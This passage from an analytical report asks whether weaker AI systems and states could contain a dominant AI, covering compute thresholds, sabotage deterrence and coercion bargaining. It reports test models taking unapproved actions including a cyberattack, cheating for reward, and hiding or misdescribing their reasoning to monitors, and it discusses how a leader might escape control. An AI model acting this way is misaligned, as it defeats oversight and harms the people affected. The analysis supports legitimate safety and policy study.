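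Great powers do face consequences for breaking rules, but in these five cases the consequences seldom made them undo what they had done. Only Britain offered to give back what it had taken, and only on terms that kept the base. Five famous cases cannot show how often great powers break rules, because violations attract more attention than compliance. A reliable rate would require a list of every occasion when a great power had both a reason and the means to break a rule, including plans that governments dropped for fear of the consequences. Most of those plans never become public.

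## Whether many weaker AI systems could check a superior one

Even the strongest of these great powers faced other states with similar weapons and equally capable leaders. An AI system could lead its rivals by much more, because there is no fixed limit on how far one program can surpass another. The coalition would also be unusual because it would consist of weaker AI systems and their owners, and some of those systems might be copies of one another.

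### Two views of a large lead

One view is that weaker AI systems could contain a superior one because together they hold most of the world's chips, money and electricity. They can divide the work, with some watching the leader while others find and repair weaknesses in their own software. If one detects an attack, it can send the fix to all the rest within minutes, far faster than an army could distribute a new weapon. The leader's discoveries also tend to spread, as researchers change jobs, companies publish results and spies steal files. To escape control, the leader would have to stay ahead of all its rivals at once, and they would have good reason to combine, since each could expect to be attacked eventually.

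The philosopher Nick Bostrom made the best-known case for the opposing view in *Superintelligence* (2014). He used the term "decisive strategic advantage" for a lead large enough to dominate all others. A system better than people at designing AI could improve itself or build its successor, and each improvement would speed up the next. Its copies might all share one goal, so it would not have to negotiate with allies or worry that they would defect. It might attack in ways that weaker systems could not recognise as attacks, or persuade some of them to help. Adding more of these weaker systems could then be useless.

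### How fast the leader would have to pull away

Much of the disagreement is about how suddenly such a lead could appear. *The Manhattan Trap* (Katzke and Futerman, 2024) sets out three conditions for the first state with superintelligence, AI that vastly exceeds people at nearly all mental tasks, to gain a decisive military advantage. Its military power would have to improve extremely rapidly, or other states could build their own systems and keep up. It would also have to stop nuclear-armed rivals from retaliating, since they could otherwise still threaten unacceptable damage. Finally, it would have to be stronger than every plausible coalition of armed forces and other AI systems, not just the runner-up. This last condition is close to predominance in the Niou–Ordeshook model.

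They argue that a gradual lead is unlikely to become decisive because the losing states would see the result coming and could spy on the project or attack it in time. They also expect gradual improvements to spread across borders, so a state could stay competitive without being at the forefront.

The first reason is weaker than it looks. Qin took more than a century to overtake and conquer its rivals, and they failed to combine in time even though they could see it happening. The second reason is stronger, but it depends on how freely developers release their work. A company that kept its best models to itself could slow the spread considerably.

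Katzke and Futerman do not predict that superintelligence will give anyone this advantage. They argue that people who want to race for it must assume extremely rapid progress, which would also make it much harder for the winner to control what it had built.

### The majority threshold in compute

AI systems run on specialised chips, and researchers call the processing power of these chips compute. The majority threshold can be translated into compute by allowing for how well each side uses it. Let *s* be the leader's share of the world's compute, and let *e* be the useful work it gets from each unit, relative to everyone else. The leader outweighs all the others combined when

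*s* × *e* > 1 − *s*

or equivalently when *e* > (1 − *s*)/*s*. A leader with 20% of the compute faces rivals with 80%, so it has to use its share more than four times as effectively as they use theirs.

| Leader's share of compute | Effectiveness needed against all the others | Effectiveness needed if only half the others' compute joins |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 19 | 9.5 |
| 10% | 9 | 4.5 |
| 20% | 4 | 2 |
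| 40% | 1.5 | 0.75 |

As with armies, a partial coalition is much easier to beat than a full one. If a leader had 40% of the compute and only half of the remaining compute was used against it, the leader could outweigh the coalition even if it used its chips less efficiently.

*Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025) similarly treats a state's power as depending on both how capable its AI is and how many chips it has. Chips take years to accumulate, but effectiveness could change much faster. Suppose a leader with 20% of the chips starts out as effective as its rivals, and its effectiveness relative to theirs then grows 10% a month. It reaches the threshold after about 14.5 months, slightly less time than the EU's Anti-Coercion Instrument would take if every stage ran its full normal length. If its relative effectiveness doubles every month, it reaches the threshold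 in two months.

### What a share of compute leaves out

Once developers have trained a model, they can run as many copies as their chips allow. Hendrycks and colleagues consider what 10,000 copies of a fast AI researcher could do. Copying can help either side. A rival that steals the leader's weights, the numbers that make up a trained model, gets the same abilities at very little cost, and most of the leader's advantage disappears. A leader that can break into other owners' data centres could run copies of itself there. If it took 10 of the others' 80 units of compute, it would have 30 units to their 70, and the effectiveness it needed would fall from 4 to 2.3.

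The formula also leaves out speed. A leader that is four times as effective might do four times as many things at once, or do each thing in a quarter of the time. The faster leader is harder to counter, because a coalition has to notice an attack, agree on a response and carry it out, and extra members do not shorten any of these steps.

Secrecy makes *e* hard to estimate. Rivals may be able to count a developer's data centres, but they cannot tell from outside how good the software in them is. They may therefore believe they are well above the threshold when the leader has already passed it.

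A data centre needs electricity, cooling, replacement chips and people to maintain it. If others control these, they could shut the leader down even though it outperforms them at every mental task, just as merchants could punish a ruler whose army they could not fight. This check is much weaker if the leader's owner is a state with its own power stations, or if the leader can run on machines the coalition cannot find.

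Finally, numbers cannot replace some skills. Suppose a weak system has a 1% chance of finding a particular security flaw each time it tries. If the attempts are independent, 100 of them give a 63% chance of success and 300 give a 95% chance. But if the flaw is beyond the system's understanding, its chance is zero however often it tries. Copies of one model may also all fail for the same reason, so 300 copies may achieve much less than 300 independent attempts.

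### How large the leads are now

Anyone can download the weights of an open-weight model, so almost any coalition member with enough chips could use one. In *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, Raschka (2026) measured each model's lag by finding the first day on which a publicly available closed model had reached the same score. On 3 December 2026, the best open-weight model, the Chinese Kimi K3.1 Pro, was 93 days behind, and the best American one, Amazon Ergo, was 177 days behind. Several earlier open-weight models were between 71 and 130 days behind when they came out, so the lag has lasted for years without becoming very long.

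Other measures give similar or longer lags. Epoch AI, a research group, puts the average since January 2026 at four months on its general index, compared with three months in its earlier estimate. Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* finds a longer lag in cybersecurity, which matters most to a coalition that has to defend itself. *How far behind are open models?* compared results on 17 tests and found a lag of four to six months on public tests but eight to ten on those with private questions. Developers may be tuning open models to the public tests, in which case the private ones are a better guide.

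Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) finds that open and closed models can both complete software tasks that would take a person less than eight hours, but that open models reach the 8-to-12-hour range about four months after closed ones. The length of task open models can complete has been doubling every 3.9 months, against 5.5 months for closed models. At those rates, open models would catch up in about 11 months, though Mozilla notes that the gap reopens with each round of releases.

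To compare these lags with the compute threshold, we need to know how quickly AI becomes more efficient. Suppose, for illustration, that the compute needed for a given result falls tenfold every year. A leader three months ahead then gets 1.8 times as much from each chip as its rivals, and one six months ahead gets 3.2 times as much. With 20% of the world's compute, it would need a lead of just over seven months to outweigh everyone else combined. By most of these measures the best public models fall short of that lead, but the lag on private tests would be enough.

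A real coalition would probably include closed models from other leading companies as well as open-weight models, and those closed models are likely to be closer to the leader. The public lag is therefore too pessimistic a measure of what a full coalition could do, but a reasonable one if the other leading companies stay out.

The leading companies also have stronger models than the ones they have made public. In November, Mills (2026) reported in *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe* that both companies had unreleased models "far more powerful" than their public ones. She drew on more than two dozen sources but gave no figure for the gap. She did report that an unreleased version of Anthropic's Claude had produced a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, which mathematicians had failed to prove for more than 150 years.

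The gap may have grown quickly. In August, according to Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026), Anthropic described an unreleased model as a "noticeable improvement" for many internal tasks, but a smaller advance than that from Opus 4.6 to Mythos earlier that year. The November report may concern newer models, or its sources may have judged the same models differently.

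If a company uses a model internally for three months before releasing it, its true lead over open-weight models is three months longer than the published figures indicate. Under the tenfold assumption, this delay alone would raise its advantage from 1.8 to 3.2 times. Mills also reports a debate inside both companies over whether to stop releasing their most advanced models. Stopping might prevent misuse, but it would also slow the spread of abilities that lets rivals keep up.

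### Whether groups of AI systems police misconduct

A coalition with enough compute still has to use it to watch the leader and act on what it sees. Srinivasan, Matthews and colleagues (2026), in *Aligning AI Teams*, tested whether AI agents that behave well alone also do so in a team. One task was to write a program that would decide which hospital patients to treat for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. The program was supposed to catch at least 95% of cases and keep the average cost to $1,000 per patient. No program could do both, so the agents had to choose between safety and cost. In each team, one agent managed the project and eight others each wrote a part. All nine ran on the same model.

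The teams' programs were much less safe than those written by a single agent. With Mythos Preview, the most capable of the five models in the study, the share of sepsis cases caught was 59 percentage points lower for a team's program than for a single agent's. The gap was about 35 points for the next two models and no more than about 5 for the other two. But when the task was to recommend news without spreading misinformation, Mythos Preview had the smallest gap, at 3 points, while the others had gaps of 12 to 17.

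The researchers attribute most of the sepsis gap to diffusion of responsibility, in which each member of a group leaves a problem to the others. Agents in teams were less likely to test the finished program. When they found that it would harm patients, they were less likely to try to fix it. Differences in testing, discovering and fixing problems statistically accounted for 84% of the sepsis gap and a smaller share of the gap on the news task.

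Peer review among the agents did not reliably help, even when reviewers were told to look for safety problems. It worked best when the manager wrote down the safety requirements and made one agent responsible for meeting them, with permission to change anyone's work. A coalition might therefore do better to appoint one monitor than to ask every member to watch the stronger agent, which would also avoid the volunteer's dilemma. But a coalition could not simply give its monitor the authority over a stronger rival that the responsible agent in the experiment had over its team.

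Other experiments have looked at which rules AI agents choose for themselves. In *Internal vs. External*, Niranjani, Kumar and Tan (2026) put six copies of one model into three simulated societies. One was a public goods game in which each player received 10 tokens a round and the common pot grew by half before the players divided it. A player could spend one token to take three from another player. Every ten rounds, the agents proposed rules and voted on them.

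In 30 runs across the three societies, no group proposed that members accept a loss to punish one another. Yet 29 of the groups adopted penalties, such as a smaller share of resources for members who contributed too little. The agents expected an overseer or the system to impose these penalties, but nothing in the simulation did.

The researchers also used an automated search to find effective rules. In the public goods game, it produced an instruction to spend a token punishing anyone who had contributed less than the full 10. Groups under the resulting rules scored 0.472 on a measure of stability with a maximum of about 0.6, compared with 0.376 for groups that wrote their own. Niranjani and colleagues think that punishment explains much of this difference, but the data in their appendix indicate that players spent almost nothing on punishing each other. The threat of punishment may have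 been enough, or the difference may have come from another rule, which told everyone to contribute 10 tokens.

When the researchers changed the game so that contributions destroyed value, the same rules made the agents keep contributing, and these groups did worse than groups with no rules. How useful a willingness to punish is therefore depends on the norm it enforces.

In both experiments, the agents in each group were copies of one model, so none was much stronger than the rest. The teams in the first experiment had no violator to restrain, and the agents in the second skipped a debate stage that might have produced other proposals. In Ye and Steinhardt's simulations, agents did report their rivals, but a platform removed the accused. These results suggest that AI systems will not automatically police a group well, but they provide little evidence about what such systems would do if a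 much stronger agent could retaliate.

### Whether weaker systems would side with the leader or share its flaws

A weaker system normally acts for its owner, who may have good reason to side with the leader. Many companies build their products on another company's model and would lose their supplier by joining a coalition against it. The leader could also offer a rival access to its best model. The leader gives up little by doing this, and the rival may value access more than its share of a joint defence. The leader can withdraw access more easily than Napoleon could have taken back the land he gave Bavaria, so a rival that accepts it remains dependent. A leader that can offer rewards may also be able to make a binding threat to harm anyone who resists.

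Rival systems may also fail in the same way. Fortune (2026) reports that models in internal tests at Anthropic and OpenAI took unapproved real-world actions, including a cyberattack on the AI company Hugging Face. A researcher who had resigned from Anthropic told the magazine that developers had no reliable way to align their systems, only "methods that can nudge AIs towards better behavior".

Similar training is one likely cause of similar flaws. Developers use reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for passing tests, and Mills reports that more capable models become better at cheating to get the reward. If several developers train their models this way, a model that should report the leader for cheating may have learned to cheat too.

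Suppose six systems each have an 80% chance of noticing a violation. If their mistakes are independent, all six will miss it about once in 16,000 cases. If there is a 5% chance that they share a blind spot, all six will miss it at least once in 20 cases, and adding more copies of the same models won't help. Systems with different weaknesses therefore help a coalition more than its total compute would suggest. The incidents at Anthropic and OpenAI show that using systems from different developers doesn't guarantee different weaknesses.

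A monitor can also fail without sharing the leader's flaws. According to Mills, the most advanced internal models have sometimes hidden their reasoning or described it deceptively to satisfy human monitors. A weaker AI system that relied on those descriptions could be just as easy to fool.

### Deterring AI dominance by threatening sabotage

States might instead try to stop a dominant system before anyone finishes building it. Hendrycks and colleagues argue that a state that makes an aggressive bid for dominance through AI should expect its rivals to sabotage the project. They call this mutual assured AI malfunction, or MAIM, after the Cold War's mutual assured destruction. *Against racing to AGI* (2025) lists the options as covert sabotage, open cyberattacks and, as a last resort, physical attacks. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025) adds corrupting the model and destroying the supply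 of chips.

A threat that one capable rival can carry out alone avoids some of the main problems of coalitions. Nobody has to wait for a majority, and the leader gains little by buying off one rival if another can still attack. Separate attempts also raise the overall chance of success. If each of four rivals has an independent 50% chance of stopping the project, the chance that at least one succeeds is 94%.

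But the value of dominance makes the project hard to deter. Suppose a state would spend 100 on the project and gain 200 if it succeeded. A 50% chance of sabotage would make the project not worth starting. If the state would gain 1,000, the chance of sabotage would have to be at least 90%, unless the rivals threatened to damage something besides the project.

A threat of sabotage also requires rivals to know when to act. Arnold (2025), in *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem*, argues that states will find it harder to observe each other's progress than the proposal assumes. Katzke and Futerman think a project could hardly stay secret, because rivals could monitor its energy use, buildings, suppliers and researchers. These signs would reveal a large project, but not necessarily how close it was to success. The reports about unreleased models at Anthropic and OpenAI have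 a similar limit.

In *Refining MAIM*, MIRI, a research institute concerned with the dangers of superintelligence, adds that rivals must be able to detect some level of progress and interrupt it early enough to prevent a system smarter than humans. They may have too little time if a project advances from ordinary to decisive capabilities within weeks. If it advances in small steps, no single step may seem worth the risk of an attack, the same problem Fearon found with small demands for territory.

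Sabotage could also start a war. *Against racing to AGI* warns that if projects became very resistant to cyberattacks and other sabotage, only ballistic attacks would be left, which would be dangerously unstable. Katzke and Futerman cite a war game in which states losing the race regularly turned to direct military conflict. Defenders of MAIM reply in AI Frontiers' *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option* that the race for superintelligence creates these tensions with or without MAIM, and that suitable safeguards could turn the impulse to sabotage into stable deterrence. They are probably right that states would be tempted to attack even if MAIM were rejected. But it would still be hard to know when a project has gone too far, and attacking a project that has harmed nobody has the same defect as other preventive wars.

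Katzke and Futerman prefer an agreement not to build superintelligence, with inspections to verify that both sides comply. In their example, two states each get a payoff of 10 if both hold back and 1 if both race. If only one races, it gets 2 and the other gets 0. The payoff for winning alone is low because Katzke and Futerman think winning is dangerous, including because the winner might not be able to control its own system. With these payoffs, a state should hold back if it thinks the other has more than a one in nine chance of doing the same, so even weak evidence of restraint could be enough. But a government that valued winning alone at 10 or more would race whatever it expected the other to do.

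## Whether norms against coercive threats would bind a leading AI system

A system that won such a race might be able to get much of what it wanted by threats, without attacking anyone. Weaker systems could try to prevent this with an anti-coercion norm, a shared rule that everyone refuses to give in to coercive threats and punishes whoever makes them. Most of the work on such norms concerns agents of similar strength, so it is unclear how well they would work against a leader.

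### Racing to commit first

Daniel Kokotajlo (2019), in *The Commitment Races problem*, considers agents that choose actions only for their expected consequences. Such an agent will threaten anyone it expects to give in without retaliating, and will itself give in to believable threats unless it worries enough about its reputation. Whoever makes a binding threat first can control those who learn of it later. In the game of Chicken, for example, two drivers speed toward each other, and the first to throw out the steering wheel wins because the other has to swerve. But both may throw out their wheels before either sees what the other has done, and then they crash.

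Kokotajlo expects AI systems to be better than people at binding themselves, because a program can change its own code and others may be able to check that it has done so. He also notes that some AI bullies may be harder to retaliate against than human ones, which would give them less reason to refrain from making threats.

Even agents that only want to resist bullying can end up fighting. Suppose two agents have $10 to divide, and the first can use at most $5. One fairness rule, the Nash solution, maximises the product of the two gains and gives each agent $5. Another, the Kalai–Smorodinsky solution, gives each agent the same fraction of the most it could get, which is $3.33 for the first and $6.67 for the second. If the first agent commits to fight anyone who offers it less than its Nash share, and the second does the same for its Kalai–Smorodinsky share, their demands add up to $11.67,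 which is more than the $10 available, so they fight.

In a later discussion, Kokotajlo added that making threats benefits an agent only if most other agents respond to incentives in this narrow way. If many of them resist exploitation on principle, a bully wastes resources, gets into damaging fights and may cause everyone to combine against it. He was fairly optimistic that advanced AI systems would handle these situations better than people do, but still considered the problem one of his main priorities.

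### Refusing with a calculated probability

Eliezer Yudkowsky, who has worked on decision theory for AI, replied that a sensible agent need not lose to whoever commits first. Suppose one agent proposes how to split $10, and both get nothing if the other rejects the proposal. The second agent thinks an even split is fair. If the first demands $6, the second accepts with a probability just under 5/6. The demand then earns slightly less than $5 on average, so the first agent would do better asking for $5. Committing to the demand in advance doesn't help, because the second agent responds the same way regardless.

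More generally, an agent that thinks the other side's fair share is *f* accepts a demand for *x* with a probability just under *f*/*x*. If the fair share is $5, it accepts a demand for $9 a little less than 5/9 of the time. This policy loses less money than always refusing. Against the $6 demand, the second agent gets $3.33 on average, and the two together lose an average of only $1.67.

Yudkowsky had applied a similar principle to honest disagreements in *Cooperating with agents with different ideas of fairness, while resisting exploitation* (2013). Suppose two agents can earn 12 each by cooperating fully and 8 each without a deal, but one thinks it deserves 13 and its partner 11. The partner should refuse that division but can accept 10 for itself and 11 for the other agent. Both then get more than 8, but the agent that asked for 13 gets less than 12, so it does not benefit from asking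 for more.

Yudkowsky recognised that if some agents always give in, the others must refuse more often. Suppose half of all targets always give in. They pay a $6 demand in full, so the other half must accept it less than two thirds of the time to bring the average below $5. For a $9 demand, they must accept less than one ninth of the time. If more than five in six targets give in to the $6 demand, the rest cannot make it unprofitable even by refusing every time. An anti-coercion norm therefore needs many followers, and each target that gives in makes threats against the others more attractive.

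In *Responses to apparent rationalist confusions about game / decision theory*, DiGiovanni (2023) objects that refusing to give in to threats prevents them only if the other side adapts to the refusal. The target ignores the bully's commitments to avoid being exploited, and the bully may ignore the target's policy for the same reason. The bully might commit to a large demand because it expects most targets to give in, or because it does not expect to lose much from conflict. DiGiovanni still expects smart agents to avoid catastrophic conflict in most cases. But an agent with a large capability lead has more reason than most to think it would lose little in a conflict.

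Experiments with language models give some support to this worry. In *AI Arms and Influence*, Payne (2026) had GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash play the leaders of rival nuclear powers in 21 simulated crises. Threats provoked counter-escalation more often than compliance, and no model ever chose to accommodate its opponent or withdraw. The models' willingness to refuse threats did not keep the peace, and conflict escalated faster when both sides' threats were highly credible. The games had only two players, so they offer no evidence about whether a bully would hold back for fear of a coalition. The models tested are also much weaker than those released since.

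### A technical solution and its author's doubts

*Commitment Races are a technical problem ASI can easily solve* (2025) proposes a way to keep incompatible commitments from ending in disaster. It considers two artificial superintelligences (ASIs) that bargain by simulating each other, so each can avoid learning the other's commitment until it has made its own. Each decides in private how much of a pie to claim and how to punish the other if the claims overlap.

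Suppose both agents claim 51%. Each first destroys whatever the other takes above 49%. It then destroys another half a percentage point of the other's share for every point its own share falls short of 51%. Each punishment increases the other side's shortfall, which leads to more punishment, but the process settles with 47% each. The second penalty is necessary because otherwise an agent could claim 70% at no risk, hoping to meet someone who asked for only 30%.

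This works well only when the claims add up to about 100%. Under the same rule, two agents that each claimed 60% would end up with 20% each, and two that each claimed two thirds would destroy the whole pie. The author expects superintelligent systems to predict each other well enough to avoid large overlaps.

A day after publishing the proposal, the author gave it a 75% chance of working, because an agent might accidentally imagine the other's threats before it had finished committing. Three days later the author found a flaw that might be fatal. An agent could add an exception to its commitment and give in to any opponent that had bound itself without knowing about the exception. Giving in would not encourage future threats, because the exception could not have influenced the opponent's decision. But if agents reason this way, those that commit blindly to large demands win again. The author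 still thought the scheme might stop a small overlap from escalating.

### When the leader can take what it wants

In the $10 example, the agent making the demand gets nothing if the target refuses. A leading AI system may be able to take part of the money anyway. If it can get *t* by force, the target has to accept with a probability below

(*f* − *t*)/(*x* − *t*)

to make the demand unprofitable. For a demand of $6 when $5 is fair, the limit is 5/6 if the leader can take nothing, 3/4 if it can take $2, and 1/2 if it can take $4. If it can take $5 or more, no amount of refusal will make the demand unprofitable.

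A large lead may also change what counts as fair. Suppose the leader could seize $7 of $10 in a fight that would destroy the other $3. If they split the $3 saved by not fighting evenly, the leader gets $8.50 and the target gets $1.50. The target can still resist a demand for $9.50 by accepting it less than 60% of the time, but refusal now protects only its $1.50 share of what a fight would destroy.

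As with the merchant guild, refusal is therefore most useful when the leader wants something the target has to provide willingly, such as years of future research or a government's legal recognition. The 2025 proposal's author agreed with a commenter that nobody bargains for a share of something they can simply take.

### Whether others can punish the leader

A norm against coercive threats can also protect targets that would give in to them. Kokotajlo points out that most people would probably pay a ransom for a kidnapped relative, yet governments suppress kidnapping well enough that it is not a major problem in most countries. But a government is far stronger than a kidnapper. To protect one another from a leading system, other AI systems would have to be able to defeat it, damage it or withhold something it needed.

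| Agent making threats | If the target refuses | If others try to punish it | What the norm achieves |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weak: cannot take what it wants from anyone | It gets nothing but may do damage | They can easily defeat it | Refusal makes most threats unprofitable |
| Middling: can rob one target but not a full coalition | It can take what it wants from that target | They can stop it if enough take part | Restraint if others respond |
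| Strong: can rob everyone, survive retaliation and do without them | It takes what it wants | They cannot impose a serious cost | Almost nothing |

The norm matters most for agents of middling strength, such as the one with 40 units, which any five of its six neighbours can beat together. A leader also counts as middling if its rivals can still do it unacceptable damage, however large its lead in other respects.

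A weak agent can still do harm if, for example, it commits to using a stolen cyberweapon unless its target gives in, and the target refuses. *Implementing surrogate goals for safer bargaining in LLM-based agents* (2026) describes a way to limit the damage. The owner gives an AI agent a surrogate goal, which is to prevent some harmless act, such as the deletion of a worthless file, and makes the agent care about this as much as it cares about preventing a real loss. An extorter can then threaten to delete the file and expect the same concessions, but nobody is hurt if the agent refuses and the extorter deletes it. This works only if the extorter believes that the agent cares about the file. Surrogate goals don't make a strong agent's own threats less effective, so it has no reason to object to them, but they also don't restrain it.

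An anti-coercion norm might help the leader, because a coalition's sanctions are threats too. If punishing a violation would leave the coalition better off, it will punish even if that won't make the leader give way. A leader that refuses threats on principle still has to take this into account, just as a borrower who ignores threats will still lose the house by not paying the mortgage. But if punishing would leave the coalition worse off, it is making the kind of threat that agents following the norm would refuse. A leader that could buy or seize most of what it wanted would lose little by supporting such a norm, while weaker systems could lose their main way of influencing it.

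### Why a leader might accept limits

A developer that does not know who will lead has a reason to agree to limits in advance. Suppose six developers compete for a total payoff of 100. Without an agreement, the struggle destroys 20, the winner takes the remaining 80, and the others get nothing. Under an agreement, the winner gets 50 and the others get 10 each. A developer whose chance of winning is *w* can expect 80*w* without the agreement and 10 + 40*w* with it, so it should sign if *w* is below one quarter. Six evenly matched developers would all sign. Once one of them thinks its chance is 30%, it would rather compete without an agreement, so the best time to agree is before anyone has a clear lead.

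In its charter, OpenAI promises to stop competing with, and start assisting, a safety-conscious project that comes close to building highly capable AI first. A typical trigger would be a better-than-even chance that the project will succeed within two years. However, the promise limits OpenAI only if it falls behind, and OpenAI itself judges when the condition is met.

A leader that expects its advantage to fade may want rules that will protect it later. This is plausible if its lead over rivals is only a few months. But the leader might instead use its advantage while it lasts, as declining states sometimes do when they start preventive wars.

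The political scientist G. John Ikenberry studied the settlements after major wars, including those of 1815, 1919 and 1945, in *After Victory* (2001). He argued that a victorious state may do better to accept limits on its power in exchange for other states' willing cooperation with an order it favours. If it exploits its advantage immediately, it has to keep coercing them, and its advantage may not last. After 1945 the United States joined NATO and helped to create economic institutions that gave weaker states some influence over its policy. Ikenberry thinks democracies can bind themselves more convincingly because foreigners can observe their debates and lobby their officials.

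The United States also needed allies against the Soviet Union, so it is hard to say how much the institutions themselves restrained it. It has since disabled the WTO's appeal court and threatened tariffs on fellow NATO members over Greenland. An AI system with a large lead might need partners even less, though its human owners might still value those partners' goodwill.

### Keeping the promise once the lead is secure

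In *Demonstrating Restraint*, Patell and Guest (2026) ask how the United States could convince its rivals that it would not use powerful AI to threaten their survival. They are not sure that AI can provide a decisive strategic advantage. But rivals that feared such an advantage might start a preventive war, so the United States could benefit from making a believable promise.

In the model, an aggressive government would gain *V* by dominating its rivals but lose *m* by breaking its promise, so it keeps the promise only if *m* is at least as large as *V*. If *V* is 20 and *m* is 50 today, the government keeps its promise. If AI then raises *V* to 500 and lowers *m* to 5 by making other countries' disapproval much less important, the government breaks it. American voters might not punish their leaders for breaking a promise to an adversary, and foreign governments can do so only if the United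 States still needs something from them.

Paying a large sum in advance to show good faith wouldn't reliably reassure rivals, because an aggressive government would also gladly pay it to avoid a preventive war, then dominate them later. Even sincere leaders may become more ambitious once domination is within reach.

Patell and Guest therefore consider ways to put something valuable beyond the leader's control. The United States could keep many of its AI chips in another country and use them remotely. If it broke its promise, the host could seize or destroy them. To avoid this loss, the United States would have to attack the host at the same time as its victim. But the number of chips abroad has to grow with the leader's total. If half of its chips are abroad and it then doubles the number at home every year, only about 6% will be abroad after four years. Patell and Guest suggest placing more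 chips abroad over time, but the leader would have to keep doing so even as it became harder to punish for stopping.

Another option is to build weapons that can fire only after an enemy attack. Rivals would need to verify that nobody could remove this restriction and that the United States had no large stock of ordinary weapons. A third option is a switch that automatically cuts power to military data centres if sensors detect an American first strike. The 2015 nuclear agreement with Iran had a similar mechanism, under which UN sanctions would return automatically unless the Security Council voted to continue relief. But a rival might trigger the switch by faking evidence of an attack, and the United States could build new systems without the switch. Patell and Guest think the United States would be very unlikely to accept such measures today.

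Weaker promises may still prevent a war if rivals are uncertain. Suppose a rival would lose 100 if the United States dominated it and 10 by fighting a preventive war. It should fight if it thinks the chance of domination is above 10%. If it sees a 50% chance that AI can provide a decisive advantage, a 50% chance that the United States would get it first, and a 50% chance that the United States would then abuse it, the chance of domination is 12.5%. A promise that lowers the chance of abuse to 30% reduces the total to 7.5%, which is low enough to prevent the war. The promise may also only need to hold until the rival catches up.

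A promise that reassures rivals does not necessarily bind the leader. If rivals give up the chance to stop the leader and its lead turns out to be decisive, they will depend on its goodwill. An agreement before deployment could reduce this risk by giving them some control over the technology. Rival states could agree on which uses of advanced AI to allow and inspect one another's data centres, or build the system in a joint project. They could also require approval from two governments before either starts a large training run, much as some nuclear weapons need codes from two people.

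Such controls would last longer than a pledge because the leader could not remove them by changing its mind. But they would work only if the other government could withhold its approval without being overpowered and inspectors could find any data centre the leader built in secret. The agreement would come too late if the leader already had a system that could design better ones on unmonitored hardware.
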